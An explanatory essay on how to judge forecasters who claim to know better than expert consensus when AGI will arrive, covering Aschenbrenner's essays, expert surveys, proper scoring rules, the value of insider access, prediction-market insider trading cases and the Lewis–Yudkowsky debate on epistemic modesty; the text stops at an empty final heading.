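# How to judge a claim to know better than the consensus when a technology will arrive

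## What the claim says and what is needed to judge it

People who need to know when a new technology will arrive mostly rely on a group's typical forecast, such as the median answer in a survey of experts or the running estimate on a forecasting website. Some forecasters reject that figure and say they can predict the date better than the group. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) made such a claim about artificial intelligence (AI) in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published that June. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, had "situational awareness" of what was coming, and he counted himself among them. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do the intellectual work of a skilled human, was "strikingly plausible"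 by 2027, and he expected machines smarter than people by the end of the decade.

Such a claim contains three assertions: that the technology will arrive at a different date from the one most people expect, that the claimant has grounds which others lack, and that others should therefore give the claimant's view more weight. Some of these can be true while others are false. A forecaster may hit on the right date by luck, without good grounds. A forecaster who has excellent grounds but cannot show them gives strangers little reason to change their minds.

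When Aschenbrenner announced the essays on his blog, he wrote that "virtually nobody" was pricing in what was coming. His forecast can be compared with *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Aschenbrenner's expectations differed from these, but the size of the difference is hard to state. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he forecast that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is a good deal less than every task. He also called this "strikingly plausible" instead of giving a probability, and someone could use that phrase for a 30% chance or an 80% chance.

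Experts' forecasts can also vary widely around the typical figure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from a standing panel of experts and attributed roughly half of the total variation to disagreement between the experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were warning of, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that he is in a minority. But a claimant who departs from the median may still agree with many of the experts.

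Aschenbrenner based his claim on trend lines. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and the efficiency of the algorithms had improved at about the same rate. He extended both lines to the end of 2027 and added the gains he expected from turning chatbots into agents that carry out work on their own. In a note to the introduction, he wrote that everything came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or San Francisco gossip. Elsewhere in the essays he wrote that situational awareness "isn't actually that hard", which is odd if only a few hundred people have it. If the facts are public and the inference is easy, anyone judging the claim will want to know why thousands of researchers had not already made that inference.

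At the end of the series, in *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner asks doubtful readers to give his view more weight and consider that he and his circle might be right, on the grounds that they are the people who invented and built the technology. He also admits to very large error bars. His argument here rests on who the claimants are, so it needs its own support, separate from the trend lines. Expertise also doesn't cleanly separate the two sides, since everyone Grace and colleagues surveyed had recently published in a leading AI venue. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) puts the burden of proof on the claimant, and mentions in passing that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Kannegieter argues that if the laboratories have unreleased breakthroughs that answer the objections, they should publish them for scrutiny, and that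 until they do, readers should treat the gaps in the argument as unfilled.

### Why a date is harder to judge than a possibility

A working example proves that a technology is possible, and a good physical argument can come close to proving it years earlier. The last of Aschenbrenner's essays opens with the British physicist James Chadwick recalling how he realised in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was possible and even inevitable, "sooner or later". Chadwick was right, but he could not have worked out from the physics when the bomb would arrive, because that depended on money, industrial effort and the course of the war.

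A technology arrives only once. If a weather forecaster has given a 70% chance of rain on hundreds of days, we can check whether it rained on about 70% of them. There is no such series for the first AGI, and any forecast other than 0% or 100% is compatible with AGI either arriving by the given date or not.

Anyone who waits for the technology to arrive before deciding whose judgement to trust may wait for decades, and by then most of the decisions that depended on the forecast will have been made. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the expert panel it runs, mentioned above, when they expected AGI, and it reported the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of AGI by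 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions, said 2047. A claim that names an early date can be tested sooner, but even that takes time. When a group of readers looked back on Aschenbrenner's essays in AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, only 13% of "the decade ahead" had passed, although several of his nearer dates have passed since. And if an early date passes without the event, the claimant was wrong about that date, but it is still almost as hard as before to choose between, say, 2035 and 2060.

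The worst difficulty is probably that people disagree about what would count as arrival. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two questions seem nearly the same, but the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Among those asked about tasks, researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Kannegieter cites surveyed researchers as expecting machines to take over AI research around 2060, thirteen years after the date for all tasks, which include AI research. Differences this large can account for the whole gap between a bold claimant's date and the survey's.

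Users of the forecasting website Metaculus answer separate questions about when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will arrive. In 2026, their median dates were September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one.

The dispute over what counts as AGI continues even as the machines improve. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), replied that neither had specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observed that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Depending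 on the definition, the same state of the world can therefore make a forecast of AGI by 2027 already correct or leave it undecided.

The partial remedy is to settle the wording and the judge in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A majority of the panel decides whether such a system exists, so a forecaster still has to predict the panel's vote as well as the technology.

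### Terms and scores

A *credence* is the probability that a person gives to a statement. The *claimant* is the forecaster who says they know something about a technology's timing that the consensus lacks. *Consensus* means the typical forecast of a named group at a stated time, so a claimant who says "I was far ahead of the experts" should say which experts, and when. The time matters because forecasts can change quickly. The 50% date for machines that can do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The *baseline* is the rival forecast against which a claimant is scored, usually the consensus.

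*Odds* are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4. A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an outcome under one forecast divided by its probability under another. Suppose one forecaster gives rain tomorrow an 80% chance and a second gives it 40%. If it rains, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of the first forecaster. If it stays dry, the ratio is 3 in favour of the second, who gave dry weather a 60% chance when the first gave it 20%. Someone who initially thought each forecast equally likely to be the right one (odds of 1) should multiply those odds by the ratio, which gives odds of 2 on the first forecast if it rains.

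*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days when they forecast an 80% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

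Scores put a number on each forecast. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the US Weather Bureau at a time when meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. The score that now bears his name is the squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

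(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

The other common choice is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0:

ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 if it rains, and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 if it does not.

The Brier score and the log score differ most in how they treat certainty. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible score, but a log score of minus infinity.

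Both are *proper scoring rules*, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really hold. (With a penalty such as the Brier score, "best" means lowest.) A penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome is not proper. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so would expect a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, but would expect only 0.20 by announcing 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. If the distance is squared, the expected penalty is 0.16 for the honest 80% and 0.20 for the false 100%. A proper rule is close to indispensable for judging claimants who may gain attention by sounding certain.

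### A claimant at 60% and a consensus at 15%

Suppose a claimant gives a 60% chance that a milestone will be reached by a fixed date, and the consensus gives 15%. Both forecasts were made on the same day and use the same written definition and deadline, which makes this case simpler than most real ones. The claimant's odds are 1.5 and the consensus odds are about 0.18, so they differ by a factor of 8.5. The claimant has to know enough to justify a difference that large.

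The claimant gives the milestone a 60% chance of being met, which leaves a 40% chance that it won't be. The consensus gives it a 15% chance of being met. Both sides allow for either result, so the outcome alone won't show that either was foolish.

The first step in judging this claimant is to find out what they have that the group at 15% lacks, since different advantages call for different evidence. The second is to check where the 15% comes from. An estimate from well-informed people with a good record is much harder to beat than a survey answer that shifts by decades with the wording. The claimant and the group then need to make predictions that differ and that can be scored before the milestone is due. A good score needs some discount for luck, because among many bold forecasters a few will do well by chance. How the claimant should treat the people who still say 15%, and how far either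 side should change its estimate, depends on the results of these steps.

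## Identifying the advantage the forecaster claims

The claimant at 60% may have *private evidence*, meaning facts that the group at 15% lacks. Or the claimant may have an *analytical advantage*, and draw better conclusions from facts that everyone has. Something may also distort the group's forecast but not the claimant's, such as the professional risk of saying strange things in public. Claimants often hint at all three advantages at once, and offer support for one as though it established another.

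Someone who claims private evidence has to show that the facts exist, that the group lacks them, and that they bear on the date. Claimants tend to skip the last part. To justify moving from 15% to 60%, a single fact must be 8.5 times as probable if the milestone will be met in time as if it will be missed. Suppose an engineer sees an excellent internal test result, of a kind that turns up 90% of the time when a milestone is on schedule. It would have to turn up only about 11% of the time when the milestone is not on schedule, and few results differ that much between the two cases. The group at 15% already expects next year's model to be better than this year's, so the engineer may learn very little from an early look at a better model that the group has not allowed for. Even a closely guarded secret can be weak evidence, because it may be almost as probable if the milestone will be missed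 as if it will be met.

A forecaster who claims an analytical advantage needs instead to identify an inference that other people missed or got wrong, and to give some reason to trust their own version of it. The best reason is probably a good record on earlier questions where everyone had the same facts. Aschenbrenner's claim is mostly analytical, since his trend lines were public.

A forecaster who says the consensus is biased has to show that the bias exists, which way it pushes and roughly how far. They also have to show that they don't have the opposite bias. Researchers who fear looking foolish may name late dates, and founders who are raising money may name early ones. If a bias makes the experts' date of 2046 worthless, there is one less reason to expect the technology in 2046, but still no reason to expect it in 2036. The forecaster can correct the experts' date only by knowing the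 size of the error, for instance because the same group's dates have run about five years late on similar questions.

The same person can have more than one advantage. Piotroski and Roulstone (2005) examined how company insiders trade their own firms' shares in *Do insider trades reflect both contrarian beliefs and superior knowledge*. Insiders' trades tracked the firm's future earnings, which suggests that they knew something other investors didn't. Insiders also tended to buy when the shares were cheap relative to the firm's book value and had recently done badly, which suggests that they were betting against prevailing opinion. Piotroski and Roulstone could distinguish the two advantages because they had a separate measure for each, but most people who claim to know better about a technology offer no such measures.

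### Knowing more and reasoning better

The philosopher Ned Hall drew the distinction between data and reasoning in *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004), a paper on why objective chances should guide our credences. Hall calls someone a database-expert if they deserve deference because they have more information. An analyst-expert deserves it because they are better at judging how one fact bears on another. The two call for different rules. Let C be one's own credence, A the statement in question and E one's own evidence:

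Database-expert: C(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x

Analyst-expert: C(A | E, and the expert's credence in A given E is x) = x

Under the first rule, we adopt the expert's number as it stands, because the expert knows everything we know and more. Under the second, we tell the expert what we know and adopt the number they then reach. The difference matters when the expert is short of facts. A brilliant forecaster who has been away for six months may have a worse estimate today than a mediocre one who has read the news, but would have a better one after an afternoon's reading.

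Hardly any claimant fully satisfies the first rule. An engineer at one AI company knows that company's secrets, but may know less than an outsider about electricity supply, chip exports or a competitor's progress. In that case the outsider can't simply adopt the engineer's forecast, because it would leave out what the outsider knows.

Deference in this sense is also demanding. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) discusses a condition called Total Trust, from Dorst and colleagues (2021). Roughly, if all you learn is that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. A reader who totally trusted the claimant would move to at least 60% on learning only that the claimant was at 60% or more. A reader who moves from 15% to 25% is treating the claimant's opinion as a piece of evidence, which is much less deferential and often the right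 response.

A database-expert who shares all their evidence with people who reason equally well loses the advantage, because everyone then reaches much the same estimate. Publishing the facts doesn't remove an analyst-expert's advantage, since the others already had those facts. Kannegieter's demand that the laboratories publish their breakthroughs is therefore a good reply to a claim of private evidence, but it wouldn't settle a claim like Aschenbrenner's.

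Claimants easily confuse better information with better judgement. Someone who lives among AI researchers hears the same expectation from many well-placed friends, and it comes to feel like knowledge that outsiders lack. But if five friends have all heard about the same training run, the claimant has only one fact, or none if they have merely read the same essays. People also make the opposite mistake and credit their own judgement for predictions they owe to a well-informed acquaintance.

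### What access to an AI company is worth

*How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, tries to quantify the value of private evidence. Buck, who drafted the post, compares a job at a leading AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information an employee would normally get, to a crystal ball that shows what Buck would otherwise learn over the next n months, including rumours. Buck would learn more from the job if n were a week, and more from the crystal ball if n were five years. Buck's own guess is that the two would be equally useful at 2.5 months.

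Some of the cases behind the estimate involve much longer leads. OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so it knew early about a model more intelligent than outsiders might have expected. It kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, and Buck thinks they would have helped outsiders predict AI progress.

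Inside information can also be a reason to predict a later date. Buck believes that OpenAI's staff knew well before anyone else that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. An outsider who assumed that every secret was a breakthrough would have moved their forecast in the wrong direction.

Insiders have been surprised too. The reaction to ChatGPT seems to have astonished the people who worked on it, and DeepSeek's V3 model, from China, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Employees know some of their own company's secrets, but not all of them, and must wait for news of other companies. Buck guesses that becoming a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Competition has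 also shortened the time before outsiders learn about new models. Anthropic, for example, published test results for its Mythos model one month after deploying it internally.

The 2.5-month estimate is one researcher's judgement, and Buck is openly unsure of it. The company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but nobody has done a proper survey. Buck was estimating how useful the information would be for making AI go well, which is different from how much it would help someone predict dates. Buck put most weight on how companies train their models to be safe, which may have little bearing on when AGI arrives, and least on secrets about algorithms, which a forecaster might value more. Buck also already talks to company researchers all the time, so someone without such friends would gain more from a job at one of the companies. Buck expects the advantage to shrink in the near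 term, then perhaps grow a great deal if one company pulls ahead and no longer needs to release its best models quickly.

A lead of 2.5 months can still move a forecast by much more than 2.5 months. An employee who learns in January what everyone else will learn in mid-March might bring their date forward by five years, just as everyone else will in March, or might leave it unchanged or push it back. Nobody can know the direction of the change in advance, because a forecaster who expected inside information to support an earlier date should already have moved to one. Inside access is therefore a reason for a short forecast only if the claimant has seen something specific that supports it.

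### How insiders act on what they know

People who learn something valuable early are often tempted to trade on it, and their trades leave records. Ahuja, Coff and Lee (2005), in *Managerial Foresight and Attempted Rent Appropriation*, used such records to find out how early managers recognise an important invention. They studied 1,269 publicly traded firms that had applied for patents between 1988 and 1990, and identified each firm's strongest patent by how often and how soon later patents cited it and how many claims it made. They then added up what the firm's insiders had spent on its shares in three year-long windows: from 18 to 6 months before the patent application, from 6 months before to 6 months after it, and from 6 to 18 months after it. A patent counted as a breakthrough if it ended up among the 10% most cited in its technical field.

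In the earliest window, each additional breakthrough patent went with about 7% more insider purchases by value (a rise of 0.07 in the natural logarithm, with a standard error of 0.03). In the two later windows the rises were 0.05 and 0.02, neither distinguishable from zero. The total number of patents made no detectable difference in the earliest window, so managers seem to have known which inventions mattered. The public had almost no information about them at the time. In 68% of the cases that Ahuja and colleagues checked, no public account of a breakthrough patent ever appeared.

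This is decent evidence that people have private evidence and act on it, but the effect is small. Even with firm size and share-price swings included, the model accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in purchases. The managers were also judging work in their own firms a year or so ahead, not predicting when a whole field would reach a goal. Investors do seem to believe that insiders at such firms know something, even though the insiders show nobody their evidence. In *Insider trading as a vehicle to appropriate rent from R&D*, Coff and Lee (2003) looked at more than 134,000 trading events and found that share prices rose more after insider purchases at research-intensive firms than at others.

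A recent criminal case involves a far larger advantage, if the allegations are true. In May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering over bets on Polymarket, a website where people trade on the outcomes of future events. The bets were about "Year in Search", Google's annual ranking of what people looked up. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (2026), alleges that he looked at confidential Google data and then staked about $2.75 million between mid-October and early December 2025, making a profit of about $1.2 million.

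*A Google engineer is facing federal charges* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the complaint describes a $937,688 bet that Bianca Censori would not be the most-searched person. Another bet backed the singer d4vd to come first when the market gave him almost no chance, and he did. The law firm Sidley's account of the case, *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026), adds that Spagnuolo allegedly backed Kendrick Lamar at first and switched to d4vd after the internal data changed.

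Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) and Sidley's account describe charges over Year in Search bets only, none over bets on a product's release date. Before the charges, Dubach wrote in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the same Polymarket account had won over $150,000 on the launch window of Google's Gemini 3.0 model, but the prosecutors' announcement does not mention this.

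Spagnuolo entered no plea at his first court appearance, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling outside American jurisdiction and that the data had no commercial value to Google, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

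Dubach, citing press reports, says that 22 of the account's 23 bets were correct. Anyone judging the owner by results alone would have thought them one of the world's best forecasters. Prosecutors allege that the owner had Google's data, and so needed no special analytical skill. If so, the record would give us no reason to trust the owner's opinion on any question that data couldn't answer.

Some bets on release dates have raised suspicions of insider trading. The Information reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025) that a handful of accounts bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Gizmodo, using data from the tracking service Unusual Whales, described 13 new accounts that bet $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser, all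 opened within 40 hours of the launch. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The company hasn't said what the bets were. The accounts that bet on release dates may belong to insiders or to people who guessed well.

In the prediction-market cases, the suspected insiders were hours, days or at most about seven weeks ahead of the public. They were betting on something their company already had on file, such as a ranking or a launch plan, and the switch from Lamar to d4vd suggests that even these records can change in seven weeks. No company has a comparable record of when AGI will arrive.

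### A claimant ten years ahead of the consensus

Suppose an engineer at an AI company estimates a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, while a survey of researchers using the same definition puts the 50% date at 2046. When asked why the dates differ, the engineer cites inside access. How much of the ten-year difference could that access explain?

How much of the gap the engineer's access could explain depends on how many months ahead the engineer is and how far the consensus will move once the same news is public. Past surveys of AI researchers suggest two very different speeds at which the consensus moves. The 50% date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which we can treat as a year apart for simplicity. Multiplying either speed by the engineer's lead gives a rough estimate of how much access could explain.

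| Engineer's lead over the public | If the consensus moves as slowly as in 2016–2022 | If it moves as fast as in 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (Buck's estimate) | about 2 weeks | 2.7 years |
| 7 months (GPT-4) | about 5 weeks | 7.6 years |
| 10 months (o1) | about 7 weeks | 10.8 years |

On Buck's estimate, access explains less than three of the ten years even at the faster speed, so more than seven must have another explanation. The bottom right-hand figure covers the whole gap, but to claim it, the engineer would need a secret that the company will keep for another ten months and that will shift researchers' forecasts about as much as all the news between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An engineer who has such a secret can identify it privately, though they may not be free to describe it to others.

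These figures favor the engineer because they are based on the assumptions that all the private news points to an earlier date and that none of the survey's respondents has similar access, though some AI researchers who publish also work at such companies.

Another check is to compare the engineer's date with those of colleagues. Suppose that several hundred of them have seen the same internal results and that their median date is 2042. Access to those results can then explain at most the four years between 2042 and 2046, and the engineer differs from equally well-informed people by another six. Recruitment may explain part of the four-year gap, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job building it. It would help to know what the colleagues believed before they joined.

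This explanation can also be tested fairly soon. If the gap exists because the engineer learned certain facts a few months early, those facts should be public within a few months, and the consensus should then move to about 2036. If the facts are public a year later but the consensus is 2045, researchers have seen them and were not persuaded, so the engineer can no longer attribute the disagreement to a difference in evidence. If the engineer replies that newer secrets now support the same date, that is a new claim that needs its own support.

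For the remaining seven years, the engineer might argue that AI systems will soon speed up AI research itself and that the respondents ignored this. The engineer can make this analytical claim in public without revealing any secret, and others can check whether the respondents ignored the effect and whether the engineer has estimated it well. Or the engineer might argue that the survey's wording made its dates too late. Wording does matter, since the researchers gave very different dates for tasks and for occupations. But that difference doesn't show which date is distorted, or that the true date is earlier than both.

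### Questions to put to one's own belief

Forecasters who feel sure they know better than the consensus can work out much of where that confidence comes from alone. It is best to write down what they find before looking for reasons to keep the belief.

- Who else has seen this evidence, and what did they conclude? If most of them hold the consensus date, the evidence alone doesn't explain the forecast. If nobody knows what they concluded, asking three or four of them is cheap.
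- Did the belief come before the evidence? Someone who expected AGI by 2036 before joining the company can't give what they saw there as the original reason, though it may have made them surer.
- What could I have seen in the same place that would have made my date later? If no internal result would have done so, the results I did see can't have made it earlier.
- How many separate facts do I have, once I count each one only once, however many people told me about it?
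- If everything I know appeared in tomorrow's newspapers, how many years would the consensus move? The difference between that answer and the whole gap is what I am attributing to my own reasoning, or to other people's bias.
- Would I have called the experts biased if they had agreed with me?
- What do I stand to gain if people believe my date, and would I have looked as hard for errors in a forecast that paid me nothing?

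## Deciding how much weight the consensus deserves

The claimant at 60% also has to find out how reliable the group at 15% is. Two essays from the autumn of 2017 give opposite advice on where to start. Gregory Lewis, a doctor then working on catastrophic biological risks, argued that people should nearly always adopt the experts' view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argued that some groups deserve that much deference and others very little, depending on whether anyone gains by correcting their mistakes.

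### Lewis's case for modesty

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* holds that your own conviction should count for no more than that of one peer, meaning someone about as well informed as you and as good at judging the question. Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who argue at length about whether a tree is an oak. Adam ends up 80% confident that it is, and Beatrice 40%. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either, so should say 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know that neither is the better judge, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too.

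Suppose that over thousands of such trees, Adam's figure is right half the time and Beatrice's is right the other half. If Adam never moves, he is off by 0 on half the trees and by 0.4 on the rest, for an average squared error of 0.08. The onlooker is off by 0.2 every time, for a squared error of 0.04, so Adam would halve his average squared error by moving to the onlooker's figure. If he cited the leaves' resemblance to oak leaves as a reason to stay at 80%, he would be counting that evidence twice, because his 80% already includes it.

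Averaging people's guesses helps more as the group grows. If the guesses scatter at random around the truth, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of ten guesses has about a third of one person's typical error, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. Where the others are experts, Lewis would have the amateur move nearly all the way to their view, because their judgment is much more accurate.

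People who reject a consensus often think they have an argument that settles the matter. Lewis gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must put low-paid workers out of work, and then discovers that professional economists are split on whether it does. The economists all took the introductory class too, so it is much more likely that they know something the student doesn't than that they forgot the argument.

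If the argument really is new, Lewis advises the claimant to predict what experts would believe after hearing it, allowing for people's tendency to overrate their own ideas, and to adopt that view. Publishing the argument tests the prediction. He also passes on Pablo Stafforini's suggestion that a contrarian and a sceptic could hire an expert to read the contrarian's work, with the sceptic paying the fee if the expert changes their mind and the contrarian paying otherwise.

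Lewis also doesn't think that showing the experts are biased is enough to justify rejecting the consensus, since the amateur may share the bias, and may have a worse record or know less. He grants that some contrarians do better than chance, but compares them to venture capitalists whose bets still fail more often than they succeed.

### Yudkowsky's case for checking who corrects mistakes

Yudkowsky's *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, uses the relative share prices of two large companies over the next few months as its model of a consensus that deserves deference. Investment firms pay clever people a great deal to find errors in these prices. Those people soon learn whether they were right, and nobody can veto their trades. Anyone who spots a 1% error can make a fortune by trading on it, and those trades remove the error. Yudkowsky doesn't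 think he can beat these prices, and thinks anyone who believes they can should doubt their own mind first.

Yudkowsky's contrasting example is the Bank of Japan, which he had accused of creating too little money. The bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and outsiders couldn't change the policy. Investors might know the policy was bad, but they couldn't profit from knowing it because share prices already reflected it. An error like this can last for years even when people recognize it. Yudkowsky reports that after a new governor set out to double the money supply, the economy grew by 2.3%, where output had previously been falling. This supports his case less than it seems to, because Japanese output had also grown in 2012 and barely grew in 2014. He calls the example cherry-picked himself.

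Yudkowsky also objects to the argument that you are probably wrong because many people who feel sure are wrong. His wife had severe winter depression that an ordinary lightbox did not relieve. He couldn't find a published trial of much brighter light, and might have concluded that doctors had a good reason not to try it. Instead he spent about $600 on 130 bulbs, and her symptoms mostly went away. One recovery is little evidence about the treatment in general, but he learned more from trying the bulbs than he could have from worrying about his own arrogance. There is no similarly cheap way to test a predicted date for AGI.

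Later in the book he considers the objection that a crackpot could defend himself in the same words. Many dreamers believe they are awake, but that doesn't mean a person who is awake should seriously suspect they are asleep, since they have evidence that the dreamer lacks. In the same way, he thinks, people should judge their own reliability from everything they know about how they reached a view, not only from how sure they feel.

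### What the two sides still dispute

Lewis can accept everything Yudkowsky says about the Bank of Japan's incentives and still ask why we should expect an outsider to do better. A group with no reason to be right may still be closer to the truth than an amateur who has none either. Yudkowsky was also siding with prominent economists, including Nobel laureates. A modest reader who consulted economists in general instead of the bank's own board might have reached the same view.

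Yudkowsky's best reply is that people have to use their own judgement to choose whom to defer to. If we averaged everyone's opinion, we would all have to believe in God. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at 10%, after discounting believers who took the belief from one another and philosophers of religion who may have entered the field because they already believed. These discounts are reasonable, but Lewis had to use his own judgement to make them.

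Lewis concedes much of this with an example. In the early 1940s, most explosives experts would have denied that a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have expected it. Someone who wanted to defer to experts first had to recognize that the question belonged to physics. Lewis suggests some shortcuts, such as finding out whether members of one group had changed their minds after talking to the other, or whether a government that could hear both had backed one of them. He admits that the more of this work one does, the more it resembles studying the subject itself.

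Both writers would assess the group before trusting it, but if the assessment were inconclusive, Lewis would stay with the group and Yudkowsky would act on his own best reading. Which policy is better depends on how often people who override a consensus after careful checking turn out to be right, and neither writer offers a count. For technology dates, Lewis seems right that most claimants have no better credentials than the people they dismiss. But few forecasts of such dates come from anything like a market in large companies' shares, so a claimant who has checked carefully needs less justification for departing from the consensus than Lewis implies.

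### Who the experts are and how they were chosen

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked how a layperson can choose between experts whose arguments are too technical to judge. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- whether further experts agree
- what people who can assess expertise think of them, including through qualifications
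- what interests or biases they have
- how often they have been right before

He thought the last might be the most useful. A layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day.

Different groups often give different forecasts, so it matters which one supplies the consensus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, well before the surveyed researchers' 2047. Someone who predicts 2036 therefore disagrees with the survey but is broadly in line with the markets. Researchers also disagree among themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 and found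 academics more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. As with the engineer's colleagues, recruitment may explain part of the difference.

The sharpest dispute about selection is over superforecasters. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argues that their opinions on AI deserve very little weight. He accepts four main reasons for deferring to people: a good record in the same domain, strong selection for being right in that domain, a habit of making correct arguments that change your mind, or much greater intelligence combined with honesty. Mathematicians meet the second criterion because other mathematicians can check their proofs. Larsen says superforecasters meet none of the four on AI. They repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), and they earned their title largely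 on short-term questions, often about geopolitics. Those he has talked to seemed to him sensible but not very knowledgeable about AI.

Critics of this view reply that a date for AGI also depends on regulation, investment and how quickly businesses adopt the technology, and that nobody has a proven record of predicting all of these at once. Skill at predicting benchmark progress may not help much with the rest. They also call the argument partly circular, since Larsen relies on his own views about AI to decide that the superforecasters reason badly about it. He answers that judging someone's arguments is a legitimate way to decide whether to trust them. That works for a reader who can tell a good technical argument from a bad one, but Goldman's layperson can't and would have to rely on the forecasters' track records. The evidence from those records is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters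 predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected advanced AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

The two groups have also answered some of the same questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on the chance that AI would soon compress six years of progress, as much as occurred between 2018 and 2024, into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to assume that AI systems already outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how soon AI will reach that level, which a reader can check long before AGI arrives.

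Larsen's argument justifies giving superforecasters less weight on narrow technical milestones, where their record is poor and other people have a better one. It is a much weaker reason to ignore them on when a social and economic change will happen, and it gives no support to a claimant who also lacks a record.

### Rewards and independence

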